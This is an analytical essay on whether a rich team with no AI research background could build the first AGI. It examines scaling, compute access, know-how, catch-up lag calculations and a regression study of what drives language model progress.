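# Could the First AGI Come from a Well-Funded Team with No AI Research Experience?

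## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several large companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build one, and people who discuss the subject usually assume one of them will succeed first. A minority expects the first AGI to come from a newcomer with a great deal of money and no background in AI research. In their view, the newcomer would start with existing software and published methods and reach AGI by adding better data and more computing power, without inventing any new algorithm.

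That expectation combines two claims, that such a group could build AGI at all and that it would do so before anyone else. A team that built AGI two years after Google would show that outsiders can do it, but it would not be first.

### How developers build a model

Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose an architecture, nearly always a variant of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. They then set the parameters to random values and run a training procedure that adjusts them.

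Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer gathers trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training procedure measures the error in the predictions, calculates a small change to each parameter that would have reduced it, and makes those changes. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Developers then shape its behaviour and reasoning in post-training, which covers all the later stages, by training it further on good answers, ratings of its own answers and problems with checkable solutions.

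A newcomer has to write little of the code for this from scratch. PyTorch, a free software framework, calculates the parameter changes automatically and runs the arithmetic on graphics chips. A newcomer can also skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

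Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a transformer, it is usually approximated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Researchers have measured how a model's performance changes with its size, data and training compute. These relations, called scaling laws, let a developer estimate the performance of a bigger training run before paying for it.

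Capability also depends on algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor, A, for how efficiently the developer's methods turn compute into capability. If unpublished techniques give an established company an A three times as high as the public literature allows, a newcomer with public methods needs three times the training compute to match it. The claim essentially assumes that money can make up that difference. Better data doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because it tends to raise A without any new algorithm. A also depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing the work and never fully write down.

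Whether the claim is true also depends on how AGI is defined. *AGI is Here* argues that AGI has already arrived, and notes that many definitions are in circulation and that most people discussing AGI have picked up a meaning from context without settling on a definition. If that essay is right, the claim is already false, since the strongest existing systems came from established developers. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) sets a much higher bar. His example is an AGI that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, and he wrote that existing AI was nowhere near that. The definition at the head of this section requires less than Byrnes does, but far more than good conversation and high test scores.

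### Who else could be first

The claim is that the first AGI will come from an outsider team that relies on existing methods, better data and more compute. An outsider team is one whose technical leaders and staff had not done AI research before the project began. There are three competing claims, and people often use an argument for one claim to support another.

- A lone outsider with a new idea. This person has little money and wins by seeing something that everyone else missed.
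- A rich outsider team with existing methods, which is the only candidate the claim concerns.
- Researchers who leave a leading laboratory to found a new one. Their company may be a neolab, the current name for a recently founded, research-first AI company that raises large sums before it has a significant product. The company is new, but its people are not.
- An incumbent, meaning an organisation already training models at or near the frontier. A frontier model is one that ranks among the most capable in existence when its developer releases it.

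It also matters who lacks experience. A property magnate who puts ten billion dollars into an AGI project may never have done AI research, but neither have most people who fund technology companies. A chief executive with no research background can still raise money, sign contracts for chips and settle quarrels. Inexperience matters more among the technical leaders, who decide which experiments to run, how to divide the compute among them and when to abandon a run that is going wrong, and among the staff who write the training code and prepare the data. If the magnate and the chief executive are novices but everyone below them came from Google, the project is an ordinary start-up. The claim is surprising only if the technical leaders and the staff are novices too.

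A team with billions of dollars can hire experienced researchers. If it does, it no longer fits the claim, and its success would count for the neolabs. If it doesn't, defenders of the claim have to explain why it turned down the most obvious help its money could buy. Perhaps good researchers refuse to join, or the founders think experience breeds bad habits, or they expect AI systems to do the expert work. Any of these could happen, but each adds a condition to the claim, and a rich team in a hurry to be first has a strong reason to hire experienced people.

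An outsider team that works for three years will have three years of experience in AI, so the definition is based only on the members' experience before the project began.

### The few-insights tradition

The claim seems to have no definitive written version. Parts of it appear in online arguments, many of them on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and often in comments on posts about other topics.

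Most of these arguments descend from a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a 2013 e-book, collects their blog posts from late 2008 and material from a live debate in June 2011. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in one AI's ability, and it was associated with the image of a brain in a box in a basement. He expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson thought that AI advanced as hardware became cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously" and as many small contributions combined.

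About fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions, judged Hanson more accurate on hardware. According to the review, the compute developers used for training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, and this growth was nearly always key to the improvement in performance. Some readers disagreed. One proposed a thought experiment in which people in 2008 receive either modern chips or the transformer paper. With the chips, they might eventually invent the transformer, but with only the paper, they would get a long way quite quickly on the machines they already had.

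The claim about rich newcomers takes the small, unwatched group from Yudkowsky and the old methods and bigger computers from Hanson. These ideas are hard to combine, because Hanson expected improvements to spread between developers and the whole field to advance together. On the review's reading, this is largely what happened, as the field settled on the transformer and a better transformer helps everyone who uses one. When improvements spread this way, a newcomer can catch up cheaply but will find it hard to get ahead.

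A later debate on the forum began with a short story in which an AGI starts out on an ordinary laptop in a residential part of Wellington, New Zealand. A reader objected that AGI was far more likely to begin on the best computer in the world, at OpenAI or somewhere similar. Another replied that it depends on what is still missing. If AGI has to be built up gradually from small ideas and good practices, the story is implausible both because a big institution would have the best system and because the world would already be full of systems just short of AGI. But if only one insight is missing, "the last piece of the puzzle", a bright and lucky graduate student in Wellington might find it.

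The objector found it somewhat plausible that AGI needs only one last insight, but gave an independent discoverer less than a 5% chance even if that is true. The overall chance would therefore be lower. The objector admitted to making the number up, but the reasoning behind it is stronger. People who work on the problem all day for high pay are more likely to have the idea, and even then there are details to settle, which might take OpenAI a couple of weeks and a single person much longer.

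In response, one person pointed to the many small research groups with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and another to newcomers who had beaten established rocket makers. The objector replied that some papers could be well over 100 times as useful as others, and that every impressive AI system so far had come from a big laboratory. The graduate students in those small groups are also researchers, so even their success would not support the claim. The story's author then conceded that the first AGI would more likely run on a supercomputer at a well-funded institution, and suggested that the AGI on the laptop might use an algorithm leaked from a large project. In that case, the story would describe an outsider who can run an AGI but did not build the first one.

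Byrnes holds the most developed current version of the one-insight view. He says he is much closer than most of his colleagues to the older scenario, in which a small team with very little compute goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in days or months. He does not think that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, will ever become AGI. His evidence that something better exists is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. He expects that once somebody finds a comparable algorithm and it starts to do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research and development. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.

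In the replies to *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader complained that only Byrnes's intuition supported the idea that the frontier would arrive through a small, little-watched group. Another offered some support for it, saying that a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later. At those prices a small group could afford many attempts. But none of this favours rich novices. Byrnes expects the path to AGI to run through researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find, and having ten billion dollars is not much of an advantage if a gaming GPU is enough.

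### Nine smart people and a compiler

Others have written from the opposite premise, that no insight is missing, sometimes in fiction. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story from 2022, depicts a sudden AI takeover using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale. A comment on another blog comes closer to the claim. Its writer imagined that the field might find every element AGI needs without anybody putting them together, until one organisation with some very smart people received a windfall of funding. The writer didn't say whether those people had ever trained a model.

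The fullest argument about that took place in May 2022, in the comments on Jotto999's (2022) *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a post about whether Yudkowsky had earned his confidence as a forecaster. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, said that AI projects now cost billions and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008. The commenter habryka, who works on the LessWrong site, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and about 60 when it released GPT-3. He thought that nine people poached from OpenAI could have made 80% as much progress as the 30 did. He added that if he sat down with eight other smart people, they could probably build a cutting-edge system within one to two years.

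Those are two different proposals. Nine people leaving OpenAI would already be researchers, so their success would show nothing about outsiders. Only habryka's own group of nine comes close to the claim, and another commenter, Zack_M_Davis, disputed it. He argued that someone not already in machine learning needs more than two years of study to reach the frontier, and that the ordinary software engineering behind a website is a different skill. He had made a couple of hundred contributions to the programming language Rust, but would still feel silly claiming that he and seven similarly skilled people could build a state-of-the-art compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) in two years, even though LLVM, a free toolkit, already provides much of what a compiler needs, as PyTorch does for machine learning. He asked why AGI should be easier than a compiler.

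In reply, habryka said that he would try hard to hire people with more of the relevant knowledge. This illustrates the hiring dilemma, since he had proposed a team of novices but turned to experts when pressed on whether novices could do it. He also said that a good number of the people who worked on GPT-3 had less than two years of experience in machine learning. That helps the claim if true, because the necessary experience may take less time to acquire than Davis supposed. However, those beginners were learning inside OpenAI, alongside veterans.

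Davis thought that the field's youth made it harder for newcomers to succeed, even though it might also put the frontier closer, because people in a young field know less about how to get anything to work. Adam Jermyn answered that not knowing how to build AGI doesn't affect how much a beginner must learn to match an expert. He is right about that, but a team that wants to build AGI first has to do more than match experts.

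Christiano's own argument was about scale. He said that far fewer than ten people built GPT-2, and probably fewer than ten built GPT-3, depending on how one counts the infrastructure, but that newer projects were larger and it was rapidly becoming less plausible that ten people could catch up. He added that founders of an AI start-up usually expand to a large staff before they build their most impressive systems. This argument counts much more against small teams than against rich ones. Christiano also observed that many laboratories had roughly equally good approaches, and that most of the variation came from how big a bet each firm was willing to make. That strongly supports the case for wealthy newcomers, provided that novices can do the engineering, which Christiano said made up most of the work.

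Ten months later Davis returned to the thread with OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, on which he had counted 290 names. The list includes product managers and lawyers as well as engineers, but habryka accepted it as evidence against him and said he had become more sceptical of his hypothesis over the previous year. He still expected many small groups to stay less than 12 months behind the cutting edge, and he thought AI coding tools had only just become good enough that a well-organised team might plausibly overtake the large incumbents.

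## The argument, premise by premise

The case for a rich outsider team has five premises:

1. Current methods are enough to produce AGI if someone scales them up.
2. Those methods are public.
3. Money can buy the necessary compute and data.
4. The team can learn the know-how it lacks in time.
5. The team would reach AGI before the incumbents.

If the first four premises are true, an outsider team could build AGI. Only premise 5 is about being first, and it doesn't follow from the others.

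### Is scaling enough?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a detailed case that today's approach will keep working. They attribute past gains to growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. They think all three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years, and that this growth will keep improving AI systems. Scaling laws for language models have held across six orders of magnitude, and compute predicts average scores across many tests fairly well. One study they cite examined limits on power, chip supply, training data and the minimum time a training step takes, and found none that would prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

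AI's achievements so far also count in favour of scaling. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, mention a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

But the evidence supports a weaker claim than premise 1. Shah and colleagues count continuing algorithmic innovation as part of the current approach, whereas the outsider team is supposed to succeed without any. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. At that rate, a team that never updated its methods would, after three years, need about 27 times as much compute as a team with up-to-date methods to get the same results.

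Several prominent researchers doubt that scaling will be enough even with such updates. The news site Transformer describes their views in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't think anyone will reach human-level AI just by scaling language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field has returned to an age of research, this time with big computers. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), wants systems that learn from experience without imitating human data. A common complaint is that AI needs far more experience than people do. Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles, while a learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving.

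Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, so doubts about it are largely a matter of judgement. Still, if Hassabis is right, premise 1 is about as likely to be false as true. Even if no big ideas are missing, he expects existing techniques to need "some innovation".

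### If AGI needs a new idea

Steven Byrnes rejects premise 1 because he expects AGI to come from a new, brain-like algorithm instead of language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that each algorithm has its own relation between compute and performance, so we can't use today's scaling laws to predict how a new one will perform. He guesses that the new algorithm could reach AGI with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022.

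An obvious objection is that if a much better approach existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. But they do happen, and he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to causal inference, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

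If Byrnes is right, a rich team using old methods is spending its money on the wrong thing. He compares the path to AGI with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and going far beyond that takes very little more. Most of the effort therefore comes before anyone knows what will work, when a good idea matters more than a data centre. Byrnes models the algorithm on the human cortex, which people have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand, without success. Once the algorithm is known, he expects that tens of thousands of actors could afford to train it. But the discoverers might need two years at most to reach superintelligence, which would leave imitators little time.

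In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but he expects the incumbents to benefit from it. He estimates how long the paradigm will take to arrive with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. In its simplest form, the law gives something that has lasted t years a t/(t + x) chance of lasting another x years. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, which implies a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. If AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of one within about five years.

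These numbers are rough, but his point about compute doesn't depend on them. He says frontier laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms, which they will try if scaling stalls, and would have enough compute to scale up whatever worked. They seem to be looking already, since OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to study new architectures. An outsider with a new idea would need to keep it secret or develop it very quickly. Byrnes's low estimate of the compute required makes an outsider's success more plausible, but only for a team that has the idea.

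Shah and colleagues think a new paradigm would struggle to get that far because the current one has a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital. Developers have committed huge sums to equipment for current methods, and a different approach couldn't use it as efficiently. Universities and companies have also trained a workforce in those methods, with 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses on Coursera alone in 2023. While the methods keep improving, alternatives look riskier and slower, and switching could leave expensive equipment idle. Shah and colleagues also know of no rival approach that comes close. They acknowledge that rising costs would make cheaper alternatives more attractive, but still expect the current paradigm to get the vast majority of research investment.

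The advantage they describe belongs to a set of methods, and any company that uses those methods shares in it. A rich outsider team can use the same chips and free software, but it doesn't automatically get the skilled workforce, the part of the advantage it lacks by definition.

### Methods, machines and know-how

Premise 2 is largely true of the basic methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* credits the strong performance of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with relatively little compute, to three improvements that anyone can read about. They are a more compact way of storing what the model has read, an architecture that uses only part of the network for each token, and lower-precision arithmetic, which takes less compute.

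However, the published methods may not be the best ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that efficiency gains are hard to forecast, especially if they come from techniques that companies keep secret. Genewein and colleagues think most gains come from many small changes that add up. If so, an incumbent could publish all its major ideas and still stay ahead by keeping the small changes secret.

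The best support for premise 3 is that the leading developers neither own nor use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has agreed to rent out a whole data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

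But the tenant was Anthropic, and incumbents are taking a growing share of the supply. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. At those rates, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Supply is already tight, and an outsider would be bidding against companies with fast-growing revenue. It could build its own data centre instead, but the largest ones take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

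A team can buy some of the data it needs as well, but much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding comes from practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks its answers. Somebody has to choose the tasks and make sure a model can't pass the checks without solving them. A team can buy thousands of these environments, but it needs some expertise to know which are good.

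The remaining requirement is know-how. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* said that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet the field needed many years of research and development to get here. Defenders of premise 4 can argue that a newcomer could learn from such a guide without repeating the failed experiments that preceded it. The newcomer might also study while its data centre is being built, and could try to get the missing experience from AI systems that do research.

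But a guide that describes a method may not teach anyone to notice when a training run starts to go wrong. People usually learn that by making mistakes on small models, where mistakes waste little money, and then moving to larger ones in stages. A novice team in a hurry has to shorten that process or risk making its mistakes on the most expensive run. The meaning of "in time" also depends on the team's goal. A team that only wants to build AGI has until its money runs out, but a team that wants to be first has to learn faster than the incumbents advance.

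### Why the leader gets there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) offers a simple model of who reaches a capability and when. In the model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer invests in compute and how efficiently that compute turns into performance. When efficiency rises, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets more performance for the same investment (the performance effect).

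In the paper's example, the largest investor is the first to gain some capability, at time 1. Efficiency keeps rising, and at time 2 a developer with a moderate budget gains the same capability. By then the largest investor has reached a substantially higher level. So falling costs let followers build something only after the leader has built it.

Catching up can be very fast. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. A critic replied that the estimate depended mainly on a few models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency. But even the highest figure applies only to matching a capability that another developer already has.

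Premise 1 therefore makes premise 5 harder to defend, because the more scale matters, the better the prospects of whoever has the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Google as a whole owned about five million, although it used many of those for other things. An outsider that relied on scale would have to overtake these companies in compute.

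### Understanding times compute

In an online discussion about what would happen if the leading AI companies closed, one participant proposed that the first group to reach AGI will be the one that maximises its understanding of what it is doing multiplied by its compute. Compute and top talent can each partly make up for a shortage of the other. This resembles the formula for effective compute, with understanding in place of A, the efficiency factor.

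Since the leaders score highly on both, an outsider that only matches them on compute still loses. A participant in another discussion suggested that a 100-fold advantage in compute is crucial, a tenfold advantage matters about as much as technical brilliance, and a threefold advantage doesn't matter. These figures are guesses, and so is the choice to multiply the two scores, but they give some idea of how much money an outsider might need.

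The same reasoning gives an estimate of the delay. Suppose the leader's training compute grows g-fold a year, and the outsider needs k times as much compute for the same result. If both spend the same amount, then after t years the leader's effective compute is gᵗ times its starting value, and the outsider's is gᵗ/k. The outsider reaches the leader's level L years late, when

gᵗ⁺ᴸ / k = gᵗ, so that L = ln(k) / ln(g).

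With k = 8 and g = 4, L is 1.5 years. The outsider would need eight times the leader's compute to catch up immediately.

The value of k here is only an illustration, but g has been measured. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, which cuts the delay to 1.3 years. Epoch AI also gave a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that growth would slow to about 3.5-fold a year. The table gives the delay in years at these rates.

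| Outsider's disadvantage | g = 3.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| k = 8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| k = 30 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Faster growth shortens the delay because the outsider is assumed to match the leader's spending every year, so its compute grows faster too. Faster growth also makes that spending harder to match.

The calculation leaves out a good deal:

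- It treats AGI as a fixed amount of effective compute, which makes sense only if premise 1 is true.
- It ignores improvements in methods. If everyone's methods improve at the same rate and effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the delay for k = 8 falls to 0.9 years. But if only the leader's methods improve, threefold a year, the gap keeps widening. With g = 4, the outsider would reach the leader's level of year two about 3.1 years late.
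- It keeps k constant. Experience should reduce k, but bigger training runs could increase it, because many past improvements Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines save more at larger scale. An outsider that lacked them would lose more as it grew.
- It assumes that the outsider has as much compute as the leader from the start. If it has to build a data centre first, the wait comes on top.

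An outsider delayed by a year or two could well build AGI eventually, but anyone who expects the outsider to be first would need to explain what would offset the delay.

### What could put an outsider ahead

A newcomer's advantage might be freedom from orthodoxy. Shah and colleagues point out that incumbents have equipment, staff and habits that suit current methods. A newcomer has none of these to protect. But if premise 1 is true, the orthodox methods work, so ignoring them is an advantage only if premise 1 is false. In that case the winner needs a better method, and the argument for rich teams with old methods no longer applies. A newcomer could instead be unorthodox about money, and bet more on scale than any established company is willing to.

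That bet would have to be very large. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and eight times that is $400 billion. An outsider might need much less, because part of OpenAI's budget goes to serving customers, and a company without customers could use all its compute for research and training. But those customers also help pay for OpenAI's next training run. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so there may not be enough spare equipment for anyone to buy such a large lead quickly.

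Many outsiders would have a better chance between them than one would alone, but it could still be well under half. If each outsider is 1.3 years behind on average, and every organisation's arrival date varies independently with a standard deviation of one year, one outsider would beat a single incumbent about 18% of the time. Against four equally strong incumbents, its chance of being first falls to about 2.7%. Ten such outsiders would have at most a 27% chance between them, and probably less, because teams that use the same public methods are likely to fail for the same reasons. For each of the ten to match OpenAI's compute budget, they would also need around $500 billion a year in total. If AGI were cheap, there could be thousands of entrants, but being rich would then hardly matter.

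A state sponsor could provide more money than most investors, and could seize chips or stop rivals from buying them. Like any rich team, it would have good reason to hire experienced researchers, so the claim best fits a state that has few of its own and can't attract any from abroad. Such a state would still start with the disadvantage k, and would have to outspend the incumbents or hold them back.

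Holding the incumbents back is the most promising route for an outsider. If they stopped improving their systems, an outsider that started with equal compute and increased it fivefold a year would catch up in 1.3 years when k = 8. It would then have to reach AGI before they resumed. A voluntary pause might leave it free to do that, but a law restricting large training runs would probably apply to the outsider too, unless it worked in a country without such a law.

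A permanent shutdown would give newcomers more time. The proposer of the product model thought that closing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic might delay AGI by decades, because few others had a serious plan to build it. Another participant in the discussion that produced the model replied that new people would take up the work as long as companies kept selling chips. The proposer also expected a shutdown to leave many unemployed researchers trying to found start-ups, which an outsider team would also have to beat.

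## What statistical studies say drives progress

An outsider team's disadvantage depends partly on how much AI progress comes from compute, which money can buy, and how much comes from methods and skill. The most encouraging study for such a team comes from MIT. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released from October 2022 to March 2025 and tried to separate the effect of compute from that of other factors.

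### Compute, shared progress and secret sauce

They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They calculated each model's training compute C as 6ND and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and keeps rising as the score approaches 100%. On the right-hand side, β₀ is a constant and the other terms are the possible sources of performance:

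- β log₁₀ C is the effect of scale. The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%.
- δ is shared progress. It depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so every developer gets the same benefit.
- ν is the developer effect, or "secret sauce". Each of ten major developers has its own value, measured against a group of small developers.
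- ε is whatever remains, such as an unusually good or bad training run.

Any of these effects can be expressed as a multiple of compute. For models from the last period, δ is 0.692 higher than for models from the first. To get the same gain from scale alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by a factor M for which β log₁₀ M = 0.692. This gives M = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5, so shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times the compute. All of that gain had arrived by the middle period, for which δ is 0.702.

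By the same conversion, a small developer would need 2.3 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and about 61 times as much as Microsoft or Nvidia, to get the same score. Efficiency also varies widely among models from a single company. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, and nearly half remained unexplained. Developer effects explained 14 to 34%, depending on which models the sample included, and shared progress explained 3 to 10%.

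Compute matters much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to it. The best model in their first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. The table shows how much each source contributed to the difference between these two models. It also compares the first model to score 15% with the smallest that later did so. The figures are rounded log-odds.

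| Source | Best model, first to last period | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the growth in compute alone predicts a larger gain than actually occurred, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Below the frontier, progress came from better methods. The compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared advances and developers' proprietary methods contributing about equally.

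### Does the result favour newcomers?

If compute explains nearly all of frontier performance and money buys compute, a rich newcomer seems at first to need little else. It can use shared progress for free, and secret sauce added only 0.3 to the gain at the top. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

However, the frontier result rests on uncertain figures. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish the size of their largest models, so the study uses estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 of them, including GPT-4.5. Without those 16, the best model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute's contribution since Llama 2 70B falls from 2.9 to 1.5. Even 1.5 is probably too high, because the study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 matches a count of all its 671 billion parameters, and the model uses only about 37 billion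 per token. Counting only those gives DeepSeek-V3 about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. If β stays the same, compute then contributes about 0.5 to a total gain of 1.8. The same counting problem may explain why DeepSeek, which is known for efficient training, comes last among the major developers.

The result also depends on assuming that extra compute helps large models as much as small ones. Mertens and colleagues ran a separate regression on the 61 largest models from major developers and found a β of only 0.467. With those coefficients, the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 consists of about 1.7 from compute, 0.8 from shared progress and 0.7 from the change of developer. Shared progress is then equivalent to about 51 times the compute, instead of 7.5 times. These numbers are rough because the sample is small, but compute is still the largest single source, and methods (shared progress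 and the change of developer together) contribute nearly as much.

The developer effect is also hard to interpret, because it combines everything that lets a company get more out of the same compute, including good datasets, fine-tuning strategies, teacher models (the stronger models used in distillation) and skilled engineering. An outsider could buy some of these but would have to learn others, and the regression estimates only their combined effect. Some of that effect may not be skill. Epoch AI's evidence review *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that compute figures for a distilled model usually leave out the compute that went into its teacher. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model in the table, by cutting down and distilling a larger one.

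All ten major developers did better than small ones at equal compute, which suggests a newcomer would be at a disadvantage. OpenAI's advantage was equivalent to having about 10 times as much compute. By the earlier lag calculation, that would put an outsider about a year and a half behind if compute grows fivefold a year. But the factor of 10 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from below 1 to several hundred. The small developers are also a poor proxy for a well-funded outsider team. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard on which 770 entries derive from only 211 base models, so many small developers were probably fine-tuning someone else's pretrained model.

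### When expertise looks like compute

The developers with the most compute also tend to have the most experienced staff, so a regression can attribute to compute gains that came from the staff's skill. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can happen. Developers test their methods on small experiments before they decide how much to spend on a large run. If those with better methods choose larger runs, both the methods and the compute improve performance, but a regression without data on the methods attributes the whole improvement to compute.

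Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute coincides with methods that are four times as efficient, so the model performs as if it had 40 times the compute. The regression would attribute the whole gain to the tenfold increase in compute. A measured β of 0.79 would then consist of about 0.49 from compute and 0.30 from methods, and a novice team that bought ten times the compute would get only the 0.49.

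The developer effects in the MIT study remove part of this bias because they account for any advantage that a company has throughout the period, but they can't account for what it learns as its training runs grow. OpenAI's staff knew more when they trained GPT-4.5 than when they trained GPT-4, and the regression's estimate of the effect of compute could include the effect of that experience.

The bias may also go in the opposite direction, as Whitfill notes, because a company with excellent methods might not need such large runs. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% when good methods went with large datasets and 93% when they went with small ones. Whitfill's limited evidence, from an older collection of models, suggests that the regression underestimated the effect of scale. Dataset size had a much stronger effect in experiments that held methods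 fixed than in the regression, though the difference could have other causes.

Even with a perfect correction, we couldn't estimate what novices would achieve with a frontier budget, because expert teams carried out all the largest runs in the sample. We would have to guess a novice team's ν to predict its score. The sample also includes only models that were finished and released, so it would leave out a team that spent $500 million on a failed run, and failure is one of the main risks for beginners.

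Matching an incumbent's compute depends partly on skill, because C counts the operations in the final training run, and two teams can pay very different amounts for the same number of operations. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that tuning the software to the hardware can make training about 20 times as efficient as a slapdash first version. He thinks a threefold improvement might still be available after many months of work. These are rough guesses, since Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, but they concern a cost that the regression leaves out.

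The study's period also matters, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were still new in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them because they had no figures for the compute these models used while answering. When they included the ten, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. In its review, Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests, and observes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

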